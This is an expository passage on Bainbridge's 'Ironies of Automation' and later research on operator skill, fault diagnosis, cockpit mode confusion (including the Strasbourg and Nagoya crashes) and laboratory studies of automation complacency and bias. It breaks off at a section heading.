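Bainbridge proposed remedies for most of these problems and pointed out that many of the remedies had limits. Alarms should direct operators to the right part of a large plant, with other alarms to check those alarms if necessary, but too many flashing lights would confuse people. Automatic systems should also "fail obviously". A controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control, so the system should report unusual movements as well as correct them.

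Bainbridge's advice on taking over from failed automation depended on the time available. If stopping a process is simple and cheap, the machine should stop it automatically. A failure that develops within seconds also needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For slower failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practiced on a realistic simulator.

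Operators could maintain their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or by using a simulator if manual control is impractical. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training should teach general problem-solving strategies. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them "to provide intelligence". The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators would get the least practice at work.

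Bainbridge argued that if operators have to check a computer's individual decisions, the computer should use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagreed with a decision could not trace it back to the point of disagreement.

Bainbridge also considered keeping people in control and having the computer assist them, an approach with mixed early results. In one study, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. She also wondered whether a very clear display might prevent learning, since people remember information better when they have to think about what it means.

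### Later assessments

*Ironies of Automation* became one of the most cited papers in its field. *Automation, artificial intelligence and robotics*, a journal editorial marking its 40th anniversary, reports 2,826 citations on Google Scholar. In *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, Baxter and colleagues (2012) concluded that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

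One of the accidents Strauch compared with Bainbridge's argument closely matches her description of a failed takeover. The officers of a cruise ship had given its automatic steering system the wrong sea conditions, then widened its steering limits to silence an alarm. They left the bridge to the second mate, who did not know about the settings. When the ship began to turn sharply, he switched to manual steering, as mariners are advised to do, but his corrections made it swing further from side to side. The ship leaned to 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured.

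Such cases show that the sequence Bainbridge described can happen, but not how often, because no accident results when an officer takes over smoothly. Strauch also acknowledges that accidents have become rarer. When Bainbridge wrote, the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year. As of 2017, its most recent fatal commercial jet accident had been in 2013. He attributes the decline to better equipment, procedures, oversight and training.

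This decline is compatible with Bainbridge's argument, which is about how people cope once automation has failed. Suppose a system used to fail 100 times a year and operators mishandled 10 percent of the failures, causing 10 accidents. If it now fails 10 times a year and they mishandle 20 percent, there are two accidents. Operators are twice as likely to mishandle a failure, but accidents have fallen by 80 percent. Someone deciding whether to automate should care mostly about the fall in accidents, while someone designing the operator's job also needs to know how often operators mishandle failures.

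Another of Strauch's cases complicates the claim about fading skill. In 1994, a captain approaching Columbus, Ohio, in snow let his aircraft's speed fall too low, and it crashed. He relied on the autopilot for approaches like this one, but he had already failed two flight examinations, including one in which he flew such an approach badly. Automation had hidden an existing weakness. Researchers who found poor manual skill among heavy users of automation could wrongly conclude that automation had caused it, unless they had measured those users' skill beforehand.

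In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that the field's usual remedies (training, procedures, design and automation) all treat people as unreliable parts that need correcting, when systems mostly work because people adapt to conditions that designers did not imagine. In one hospital, for example, staff had to reconfigure a new patient monitor before every heart bypass operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Hollnagel and Dekker also say that Bainbridge did not explicitly address the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one task without changing the rest of the work. Her paper still gives good reasons to reject that assumption, since she describes how automating control makes monitoring and recovery harder.

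Their point about adaptation is important for unanticipated failures, because somebody has to depart from a plan that doesn't cover the situation. But they support it with examples rather than a measure of how often adaptation helps, and adaptation can also do harm. The staff at Three Mile Island had adapted to a drain pipe that always ran hot, which made it easier to dismiss the temperature that should have revealed the open valve.

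### What studies could test

Several of Bainbridge's claims are empirical, and a study could find them to be wrong.

| Claim | Useful comparison | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill fades without use | The same people's unaided work before and after a long period with automation | No decline |
| People who only watch miss rare faults | People watching a process and people controlling it, given the same faults | Equal detection |
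| Later generations will cope less well | Operators who once worked by hand and operators who never did | Equal recovery from the same failures |
| Knowledge of the process helps in unusual situations | Operators taught how a system works and operators taught only procedures, given a fault new to both | No advantage from the extra knowledge |

Strauch cites an earlier experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one. Researchers have since measured the loss of skill in pilots and doctors. The claim about later generations of operators is harder to test, because those who once worked by hand also tend to be older and more experienced.

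Bainbridge's claim that designers leave operators the tasks they can't automate is close to true by definition, so a study could only measure how many such tasks remain and how difficult they are. Her claim that nobody can check a faster computer in real time is also partly a matter of logic, but its practical importance depends on whether people can judge a result without repeating the work. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 89 by 97 to check the answer is quick. An operator has no such check on a furnace setting that looks normal today but damages the lining over the next month.

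## Whether understanding helps with faults never seen before: experiments from 1977 to 2007

If Bainbridge was right that knowledge of a process helps operators in unusual situations, people who know how a plant works should diagnose a new fault better than people who know only its procedures. Psychologists were testing this by the 1970s, with mixed results. General theory made little difference, but knowing how the parts of a particular machine connect made a large difference in one small laboratory study, and probably helps with new faults that resemble old ones. Engineers meanwhile developed two approaches that rely less on the operator's memory: procedures that protect a plant before anyone knows what is wrong, and displays that show when its readings are inconsistent with each other.

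### Theory and rules of thumb

Shepherd, Marshall, Turner and Duncan (1977) compared three ways of training people to diagnose plant failures from a control panel: theory, diagnostic rules, or neither. Embrey (2009), in *A Human Factors Approach to Managing Competency in Handling Process Control Disturbances*, cited this as one of several early studies suggesting that most operators diagnosed faults using rules of thumb rather than principles.

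A diagnostic rule links a set of symptoms to a cause. In Embrey's example, if a car will not start although the starter motor turns and the battery is strong, the driver should check the fuel gauge. Such rules are quick to apply, but they fail when two faults have the same symptoms. Embrey also lists eight faults of an electric pump with the readings that each produces. A completely blocked filter and a sheared coupling give the same pressures, levels, flow and motor current. Only the sound differs. The pump rattles when the filter is blocked, and the motor hums when the coupling has sheared, but an operator in a distant control room might hear neither. An operator could also easily mistake a ninth fault, missing from the list, for whichever of the eight it most resembled.

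Other rules guide the search without naming a cause, so they can work on faults that nobody has listed. If no liquid comes out of a long pipe, for example, an operator can measure the pressure halfway along to learn which half contains the problem. Goodstein (1986), in *Training Diagnostic Skills for Nuclear Power Plants*, reported that skilled troubleshooters in electronics, petrochemicals and aviation used general search strategies like this, and that the strategies worked on faults they had never met and did not depend on formal theory. Fifteen years after the three-way comparison, Shepherd (1992) wrote in *Training Process Control Skills* that trainees who learn to analyze a problem can transfer the skill to non-routine situations, while trainees who learn to recognize patterns cannot.

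### Knowing a theory and using it

*The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving* (Morris and Rouse, 1985) tested the value of theory more directly. Participants ran PLANT, a computer simulation in which fluid flows through a series of tanks joined by valves. They had to keep up production while diagnosing familiar and unfamiliar failures. Everyone received minimal instructions. Some also received operating procedures, some principles describing how the process behaves, and some both.

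A written test at the end showed that the groups knew different things, but this made no difference to how well they met the production goal or diagnosed unfamiliar failures. The people who had received procedures did control the plant more steadily.

Morris's doctoral dissertation, *Human Problem Solving in Process Control* (1983), appears to describe the same experiment. She reports that the group that received both kinds of instruction also learned how the principles related to the procedures, but they were still no better at diagnosing unfamiliar failures. She recommended putting effort into good procedures, being sparing with theory, and helping operators use the knowledge they already have.

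The PLANT experiment shows that people can learn something about a system without getting measurably better at finding its faults. A person may know that the level in a tank rises when more flows in than out, and still not think to compare the three readings when a valve sticks. The experiment doesn't prove that principles are useless, because it could have missed a modest difference.

Researchers came to treat knowing the theory behind a system and using that knowledge as separate things to teach. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) summarize a review by Morris and Rouse that distinguished instruction in theory from guidance in using knowledge of the system. The review's other categories were practice in troubleshooting and guidance in applying rules. Shepherd thought the usual timetable widened the gap between theory and its use. Companies taught plant theory in a classroom block because it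 was easy to organize, then expected trainees to draw on it later at the simulator. He argued that trainees turn knowledge into skill by applying it to practical problems, so instructors should plan theory and practice together.

### A model of one device

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught much more specific knowledge. Participants had to make a light flash on a small control panel. Half of them first learned that the panel fired the "phasers" of the starship in *Star Trek*. They learned that power flowed through a booster into two accumulators and that a selector connected one accumulator at a time to the phasers, but not how any of the parts worked inside. The other half learned only which controls to operate.

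In their first experiment, 40 people learned ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Those who knew the story learned a procedure 28 percent faster on average. Across three later tests, they used a correct procedure 80 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the others. By the last test, a week later, the difference had narrowed to 78 percent against 71 percent. Learning the story took an average of 1,141 seconds, which was more than the roughly 760 seconds it saved over the ten procedures.

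The participants had practiced those malfunctions. In the second experiment, ten new people had to work out for themselves what to do, which is closer to handling an unanticipated failure. Each run included the same eight malfunctions.

| Average actions per malfunction | Knew how the device worked | Did not know |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 9.2 | 23.1 |
| Second run | 8.4 | 10.7 |
| Third run | Only one person needed it | 8.2 |

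The people who knew how the device worked needed 60 percent fewer actions than the others on the first run, but only about 21 percent fewer on the second. By their third run, the others were as efficient as the informed group had been on its second. Understanding therefore helped most on the first run, and operators often meet a rare failure only once.

The uninformed group found the answers mostly by trial and error. On the first run, 57 percent of their button presses made no sense given how the device worked, such as pressing the button for one accumulator while the selector was on the other, compared with 15 percent for the informed group. The panel controlled nothing, so trial and error only took these participants extra time, but the crew of a real reactor could not safely try 23 actions to see what happened.

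People who knew how the device worked did not always use that knowledge. In one of the first experiment's malfunctions, the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers would not fire. The light meant that the accumulator was working, so the phasers had to be broken and there was no point in trying the other accumulator. Yet 80 percent of the informed group tried it, as did 90 percent of the uninformed group. Kieras and Bovair suggested that people had merged several procedures into one rule of trying the other accumulator before giving up. This looks very much like Rasmussen's familiar short cut.

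Knowing the story may also have encouraged some mistakes. The informed group made fewer errors overall, but 28 percent of its errors consisted of not pressing the firing button and wrongly concluding that the device was dead, compared with 5 percent of the others' errors.

In a follow-up report, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras concluded that the story had helped because people could infer the exact procedures from it, and that the device's overall purpose and the principles behind it were not important. This would explain the result with PLANT if the principles taught there did not help people decide which tank to check or which valve to move. But the tasks also differed in other ways. The phaser panel had a handful of parts and changed only when the user acted, while PLANT kept changing as people thought.

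### How far the knowledge carries

Research after the mid-1980s found more evidence that understanding helps. Embrey cites several studies that found knowledge of principles to be critical, and he stresses that trainees in these studies learned how a specific plant operates, not general chemical engineering. Patrick and Haines (1988), for instance, gave trainees an overview of a plant's main components, its flows and how one variable affected another.

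In one experiment, people learned to find faults in a simulated chemical plant using either a technical story about the plant or a set of diagnostic rules of thumb. Both groups got better at faults they had already met. The story group did better than the rules group on new faults from the same categories. Neither group could solve new faults from different categories.

This only partly supports Bainbridge. Knowing how a plant works might help an operator trained on one stuck valve to diagnose another, but not to diagnose a type of fault that the training left out, and the worst unanticipated failures may well be of that type. The fault-finders were also newly trained, so people with years of experience on one plant might do better.

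Embrey cites Hockey, Sauer and Wastell (2007) as evidence that stress disrupts diagnosis by rules less than diagnosis from principles. In their simulated process, people who had learned how the system worked did better at the main control task, especially when the faults were complex or less familiar. But people who had learned procedures did better at lower-priority tasks, and noise impaired them less. Serious emergencies are usually both unfamiliar and stressful, so it is hard to say which training would help more.

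### Protecting the core before finding the cause

The nuclear industry's answer after Three Mile Island was to make diagnosis less urgent. An older type of emergency procedure began with a named event, such as a stuck-open relief valve, so the crew had to identify the event before they could choose the right page. A symptom-based procedure begins with conditions that must hold whatever has happened, known as safety functions. A simplified version for a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island might ask the crew to work through these checks:

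1. Has the nuclear reaction stopped? If not, insert the control rods or add boron, which absorbs neutrons.
2. Is the coolant well below its boiling point at the present pressure? If not, run high-pressure injection at full flow, whatever the pressurizer level.
3. Are the steam generators receiving feedwater? If not, restore it or find another way to remove heat.
4. If all three conditions hold, look for the cause, and keep repeating the checks.

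The second check needs only a temperature, a pressure and a table of boiling points. At the plant's normal pressure of 2,155 psi, water boils at roughly 645°F, so coolant at 580°F is about 65 degrees below boiling. If the pressure drops to 1,300 psi, the boiling point drops to about 577°F, and the same coolant starts to boil without getting any hotter.

If the crew at Three Mile Island had followed the second check, they would have turned the pumps back up within minutes and could then have looked for the leak while water covered the core.

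The procedure depends on correct readings and working pumps. The best response can also depend on the cause. If the leak is in a steam generator tube, injecting more water than necessary pushes more radioactive coolant through the hole, so somebody still has to diagnose the cause. The people who write the procedure must also know which conditions matter. Babcock & Wilcox's trainers believed and taught that level and pressure fell together in any leak, and they might just as easily have written that into a symptom-based procedure.

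Goodstein also noted that instructions for unforeseen situations can only be general. They usually amount to bringing the plant to a safe condition, which in most cases means shutting it down. Operators take professional pride in keeping production going, so they may hesitate to follow an instruction to shut down when they are uncertain. The approach also works only if the plant has a safe condition. Where one exists, Embrey recommends teaching operators a general strategy for reaching it, because reasoning from principles takes time.

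### Displays that show a broken constraint

Another approach leaves the diagnosis to the operator but makes the evidence harder to miss. Rasmussen and Vicente (1988), in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, called this approach ecological interface design. They wanted displays that would support practiced action, rule-following and reasoning, without forcing people to reason about tasks that don't require it. These displays show physical relationships, and even an unforeseen fault will break one of them if it changes where matter or energy goes.

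Suppose a tank has straight sides and a floor area of 10 square meters, and its meters show 500 liters a minute flowing in and 400 flowing out. Because water doesn't disappear, the volume gained must equal the inflow minus the outflow, multiplied by the time. The tank should gain 100 liters a minute, which raises the level by 1 centimeter a minute, or 10 centimeters in ten minutes.

Suppose the level has risen by only 4 centimeters after ten minutes. The tank has gained 400 liters instead of 1,000, so 60 liters a minute are unaccounted for. On an ordinary panel, the inflow, outflow and level could all be within their normal ranges, and no alarm would sound. An ecological display would show the rise expected from the two flows next to the actual rise, so the operator would see the gap without doing any arithmetic.

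The gap could mean that the tank is leaking or that one of the instruments is wrong. An operator who understands the tank can close the inlet and outlet valves and watch the level. If it keeps falling by 0.6 centimeters a minute, the tank has a leak. The display helps the operator detect the fault and narrow down its cause, but the operator still has to think of the test.

Measurement error can make small faults undetectable. If each flow meter may be off by 2 percent, the two errors can add up to 18 liters a minute, so operators could not be sure of a leak of 15 liters a minute. A fault can also leave the displayed relationship intact. If the wrong chemical enters the tank at the right rate, the inflow, outflow and level will still agree. Designers also need sensors for every quantity in the relationship. The operators at Three Mile Island had no direct measurement of the water covering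 the core, and rearranging their existing instruments would not have provided one.

Rasmussen and Vicente's 1988 paper made a good argument for its design principles and gave an example of their use, but it did not measure their benefit. Measuring it requires comparing people who use different displays on the same faults over time, which Vicente and colleagues set out to do in a 1997 longitudinal study of fault management.

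### Which step understanding helped

In the training experiments, understanding helped people diagnose faults and recover from them when it meant knowing how the parts of the particular machine connect. The clearest estimate of the benefit is 60 percent fewer actions on a first encounter, but it comes from ten people using a panel where mistakes did no harm. It would be unwise to expect the same figure from professional operators in a large plant.

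Kieras and Bovair's participants had no trouble detecting faults, because they were watching for a light that either flashed or didn't. They also knew that the device would sometimes break down. A supervisor whose machine has worked for years has no such warning, and may never start to reason about what is wrong, even with a good understanding of the machine.

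## Mode confusion in automated cockpits, 1988–2013

Airliners introduced in the 1980s had computers that could fly most of a route, and pilots sometimes misunderstood what the computers were doing even when every part worked as designed. The usual problem was mode confusion, which means being wrong about which mode an automated system is in, and therefore about how it will behave. Mode confusion contributed to several fatal crashes between 1990 and 2013. Simulator flights also exposed gaps in experienced pilots' knowledge that ordinary flying rarely revealed.

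### How a flight mode changes

A flight mode is a rule that the automation follows to control part of the flight, such as holding an altitude or descending at a fixed rate. Pilots select modes with buttons and knobs, set targets such as a speed or an altitude, and read the active modes from abbreviations on a screen. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, described three ways in which a mode can change:

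- The pilot selects a new one.
- The aircraft reaches a target. An autopilot that is climbing to a chosen altitude switches modes by itself to level off there.
- A protection takes over. If a pilot of a Boeing 737-300 asks for such a steep climb that the speed drops too far, the automation abandons the chosen climb rate and switches to a mode that keeps the speed safe.

The effect of a pilot's action can also depend on what the aircraft is doing at the time. In 1990, an Airbus A320 pilot approaching Bangalore, India, selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft happened to be within 200 feet of its previous target, the selection switched it into "open descent", a mode that idles the engines and controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. Without power, the aircraft could keep its speed only by descending steeply. According to Sarter and Woods, the crew discovered this 10 seconds before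 impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle.

*Ironies of Automation* had warned about operators taking over from a failed machine, but mode confusion can occur when the machine is working properly. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* treats it as a breakdown between person and machine, because it requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently depending on the mode. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, the psychologist Earl Wiener wrote that the new equipment was highly reliable and worked "as advertised", but created opportunities for new and more serious errors.

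### What experienced pilots did not know

In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) described a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload and errors. Sarter and Woods reported from his survey that about 55 percent of pilots with more than a year on the 757 agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20 percent agreed that there were modes and features they still didn't understand.

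Sarter and Woods gave 737-300 pilots at one airline the same two statements. About two-thirds agreed with the first and 45 percent with the second. Only 135 of the 887 pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages are uncertain. The pilots' descriptions of their experiences are more useful. Twenty-eight reports described mode changes the pilot had not commanded. In another case, a crew had leveled off lower than planned but had not updated the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, then descended at 6,000 feet a minute to catch up.

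To test pilots' knowledge directly, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen were experienced, averaging about 1,000 hours in highly automated aircraft, and six were finishing their training.

| Task or question | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Routine tasks, such as changing the route | Fewer than 6 had any difficulty |
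| Describe how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 omitted a necessary step |
| Predict the two main mode indications during takeoff | 5 predicted both |
| Get out of the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's radio beams | 3 knew all three methods; 7 knew none |

The missing step in the abandoned takeoff was disconnecting the autothrottle, which controls engine power. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles toward takeoff power, so they move forward again if a pilot pulls them back and lets go. Three of the 16 pilots realized this when the researchers asked about it. This resembles the results with PLANT, where people had learned principles they didn't use.

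The pilots described the abandoned takeoff rather than performing it, and some argued afterwards that they would have held the throttles back by hand, which would have worked. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who hadn't foreseen the problem would do this. Experience made a major difference on only three tasks, although a comparison of 14 pilots with six could easily miss a moderate effect.

Some pilots also took several minutes to notice that the radio beam guiding their descent had failed. They were looking straight at the display, but the only sign of the failure was that some symbols had disappeared.

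Ordinary flying did little to fill the gaps in pilots' knowledge. They relied on a few familiar modes and seldom met situations in which the others mattered, so they had no reason to suspect they were missing anything. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots' ratings of their own understanding are therefore weak evidence of it, and the surveys may have understated the problem.

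### Strasbourg, 1992: two meanings of 33

On January 20, 1992, Air Inter Flight 148, an A320, flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg at night in cloud, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The crew had planned to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute.

The A320's autopilot could descend at either a chosen angle or a chosen vertical speed. Pilots set both values with the same knob and read them in the same window. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "3.3", while 3,300 feet a minute appeared as "33", without the last two zeros. The letters showing which mode was active were about a third as tall as the numbers.

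The rate of descent is the ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the descent angle. The aircraft's ground speed was about 170 knots, or 17,200 feet a minute, so the planned 3.3-degree descent required about 17,200 × tan 3.3° (0.0577), or 990 feet a minute. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* gives 800 feet a minute, which would be right at about 137 knots. The aircraft actually descended at 3,300 feet a minute, more than three times the planned rate. At 170 knots, that corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees, the angle at which the aircraft hit the mountain.

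The investigators never proved how the value was set. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) retained three possible explanations. The captain may have meant to set an angle but forgotten to change modes or pressed the wrong one of two identical buttons. He may have meant to use vertical speed but dialed in the 3.3 he had worked out while preparing the approach. Or the equipment may have misread a correct selection, which the investigators considered very improbable.

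Whichever explanation is correct, the crew had nearly a minute to notice. The vertical speed display turned amber about 40 seconds before impact. Twelve seconds later the captain extended the airbrakes because the aircraft was flying too fast, but he apparently did not ask why it was speeding up. The aircraft was about 550 feet below the minimum altitude when it passed a checkpoint, and neither pilot mentioned it. Both were concentrating on lining up with the runway. The captain had 8,806 flying hours but only 162 on the A320, and the co-pilot had about 60 on it.

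### Nagoya, 1994, and San Francisco, 2013

In April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally triggered go-around mode, which adds power and climbs away from the runway. The crew wanted to continue the landing, but the autopilot came on while the aircraft was still in that mode. The first officer pushed the control column forward, apparently expecting to override the autopilot, but in this mode pushing did not disconnect it. The autopilot responded by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the large surface at the tail, further and further toward nose-up. When the captain took over and tried to climb away, the nose rose steeply and the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

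The crew had realized they were in go-around mode, but did not know how to leave it or what the autopilot would do in the meantime. Sarter and Woods had found the same kind of gap in knowledge when they asked pilots to leave the approach mode.

In July 2013, a captain who was new to the Boeing 777 was landing Asiana Flight 214 at San Francisco. He believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. While trying to descend faster, he selected a mode that instead began a climb toward the higher altitude set for a missed approach. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. The autothrottle then went into "hold", a mode in which it stays on but leaves the throttles where the pilot has put them and does not control speed. The aircraft slowed from its target of 137 knots to about 103 and struck the seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people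 on board died.

In both accidents, the automation did what its designers had intended, but the crews expected something else. Neither accident began with a failed sensor, unlike Air France 447 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

### Comparing two state diagrams

Analysts can identify some potential mode confusion before anyone flies the aircraft. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces the problem to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and not predicting what comes next. To look for errors of prediction, analysts can draw two state diagrams, one for the machine and one for the pilot's mental model, each showing the possible states and the events that lead from one to another. They then apply the same events to both diagrams and look for a point where the predicted behavior differs.

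In a simplified example, an autopilot is climbing to 5,000 feet. The pilot can turn a wheel to change the rate of climb, and believes that the aircraft will always stop at 5,000 feet. This is true for most of the climb, but close to 5,000 feet the autopilot automatically enters a leveling-off mode in which turning the wheel cancels the stop.

| Event | Machine's state | State in the pilot's model | Same prediction about stopping? |
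|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climbing, will stop | Climbing, will stop | Yes |
| Pilot turns the wheel | Climbing, will stop | Climbing, will stop | Yes |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Leveling off | Climbing, will stop | Yes |
| Pilot turns the wheel again | Climbing, will not stop | Climbing, will stop | No |
| Aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Climbing, will not stop | Holding 5,000 feet | No |

The pilot's model is simpler than the machine, but this causes harm only in the fourth row. A pilot could turn the wheel early in a hundred climbs and find the model correct every time. To fix the problem, designers could keep the stop in place whenever the wheel turns, or instructors could teach pilots about the leveling-off mode. Changing the machine removes the disagreement for everyone, while training helps only the pilots who remember it under pressure.

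Real systems have too many combinations of modes to check by hand. Ten subsystems with four modes each have 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. Computer scientists have therefore used model checkers, programs that explore every state a system can reach. These programs can find surprises that nobody had thought to list, so they are more useful against unanticipated failures than a catalog of known errors.

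The search can still find only what follows from the two diagrams. An analyst has to guess the pilot's model from manuals, training and interviews, and a real pilot's beliefs are probably vaguer and less consistent. If the machine's diagram leaves out sensor failures, the search will not cover them. A pilot can also understand both modes and lose track of which one is active, as may have happened at Strasbourg. To catch that, the analyst must include the displays in the analysis and look for states that behave differently but look nearly the same.

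### Were these interface faults that have since been corrected?

The accidents led to corrections. Airbus changed the A320's display to show vertical speed in four digits, so that 3,300 feet a minute no longer looked like an angle of 3.3 degrees. It had already offered airlines a modification that disconnected the A300's autopilot when a pilot pushed hard on the column in go-around mode, and the French authorities made this compulsory after the Nagoya accident. In 2006, the FAA revised its autopilot standard for new designs to require controls and displays that minimize crew confusion, and an autopilot that does not create a danger when a pilot overrides it. A 2013 rule set broader requirements for flight crew equipment.

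These were real improvements, and blaming pilots' poor understanding would not have justified forgoing them. But corrections can be slow to reach the aircraft that need them. China Airlines had not yet installed the autopilot modification on the A300 that crashed at Nagoya, and rules for new designs did little for the 777, which had been in service since 1995.

Similar problems kept recurring. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) still described mode confusion as a concern for the industry, and quoted an earlier call by the US airlines' trade association for near-term action on "commonly occurring" mode errors. The French accident investigation bureau, BEA (2013), examined an incident in which a pilot had disconnected the autopilot during an approach and was raising the nose while the engines idled, although the automation's guidance was to lower the nose to keep up speed. Such cases don't show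 how often mode confusion occurs per flight, and it may well have become rarer, but they make it hard to believe that a few bad displays were the whole problem.

Pilots may not need to understand every mode, because they can catch some errors by checking the aircraft's altitude and speed. At Strasbourg, comparing the altitude with the approach chart would have revealed the error even if neither pilot knew which mode was active. At San Francisco, the airspeed display showed the danger regardless of what the captain believed about the autothrottle. Like symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants, these checks let operators recognize a problem before they diagnose its cause. They work only if pilots keep making them, even when the automation gives them no reason to.

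## Laboratory studies of people monitoring reliable machines, 1993–2020

In a laboratory, researchers can present dozens of people with the same failure, change one feature of the machine, and count how many people catch the failure and how many miss it. Accident investigators can't rerun an accident with another crew or with less automation, and their reports leave out the flights on which a pilot looked at the altimeter in time.

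The machines in these experiments fail much more often than real ones. In one of the studies below, each person handled 100 events in about 67 minutes. If the machine had failed once in 10,000 events, a participant would have needed 111 hours on average to see one failure. The researchers therefore made it fail in 12 events out of 100, so participants had far more reason to distrust it than most people who supervise real machines.

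### Watching a machine while doing something else

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share it detected stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

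After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching what it missed than people whose routine varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues described this as the first experimental evidence that complacency, meaning checking an automated system less often than its risk of failure warrants, harms performance.

When monitoring was the only task, people caught the malfunctions very efficiently, whether or not the automated routine's reliability varied. They could therefore do the monitoring, but did it less well when other work competed for their attention. The sessions lasted only about half an hour and malfunctions were fairly common, so these results don't refute Bainbridge's claim that people can't watch an uneventful display for longer than that.

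In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman made the task more like real supervision by having people watch for a single failure. People were less likely to catch the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early. Parasuraman and Manzey later concluded in a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that both experts and novices become complacent and that simple practice does not overcome it.

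### Following a machine's silence and its advice

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking the evidence oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not signal it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction that other information contradicts.

In *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report for NASA, Linda Skitka described an experiment that measured both. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students with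 the aid knew it could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

A poor mental model does not easily explain these errors. The students knew that the aid was fallible, and the correct information was on the same screen. They underestimated its reliability, guessing that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Those who believed that its job was to take over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors.

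Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and lost about 6 on the 12 it got wrong. The aid would have made things worse if each of those 6 extra errors did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a routine miss.

A second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a co-pilot made no detectable difference to either kind of error, although the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to work on. Neither showing the word "Verify" next to each instruction nor telling students that they must check every instruction made a detectable difference.

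Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Parasuraman and Manzey write in their review that training cannot prevent automation bias. This result is consistent with their claim if "prevent" means "eliminate", but a one-third reduction in wrong instructions followed would still be very worthwhile.

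The unequal effect of training suggests that the two kinds of error have different causes. A student has a cue to check the automation when it gives an instruction, but not when it is silent. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) objected to the term "over-reliance" for a similar reason. They argued that several mechanisms can produce errors that look like excessive trust, so the usual remedies of training and new procedures will not address every mechanism. Their evidence came partly from a study in health care, where researchers have also found automation bias.

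### Taking over after a failure

The experiments so far tested whether people notice a failure. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied how people take over after one. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions using stored rules, and then made the system fail. After the failure, people decided more slowly when they had low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening and what would happen next. This slower or poorer takeover by people who have been watching a task is called the out-of-the-loop problem.

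The amount of control people had kept before the failure affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one. People are unlikely to lose much skill during a short experiment, so this result supports Bainbridge's point about operators taking over without a feel for the process more than her point about fading skill.

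The effect does not appear in every study. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested various ways of dividing another control task between a person and a computer. In a later reanalysis, more automation was associated with better performance while the machine worked, but had almost no relationship with performance after it failed. Situation awareness was better with more automation.

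### Eighteen experiments combined

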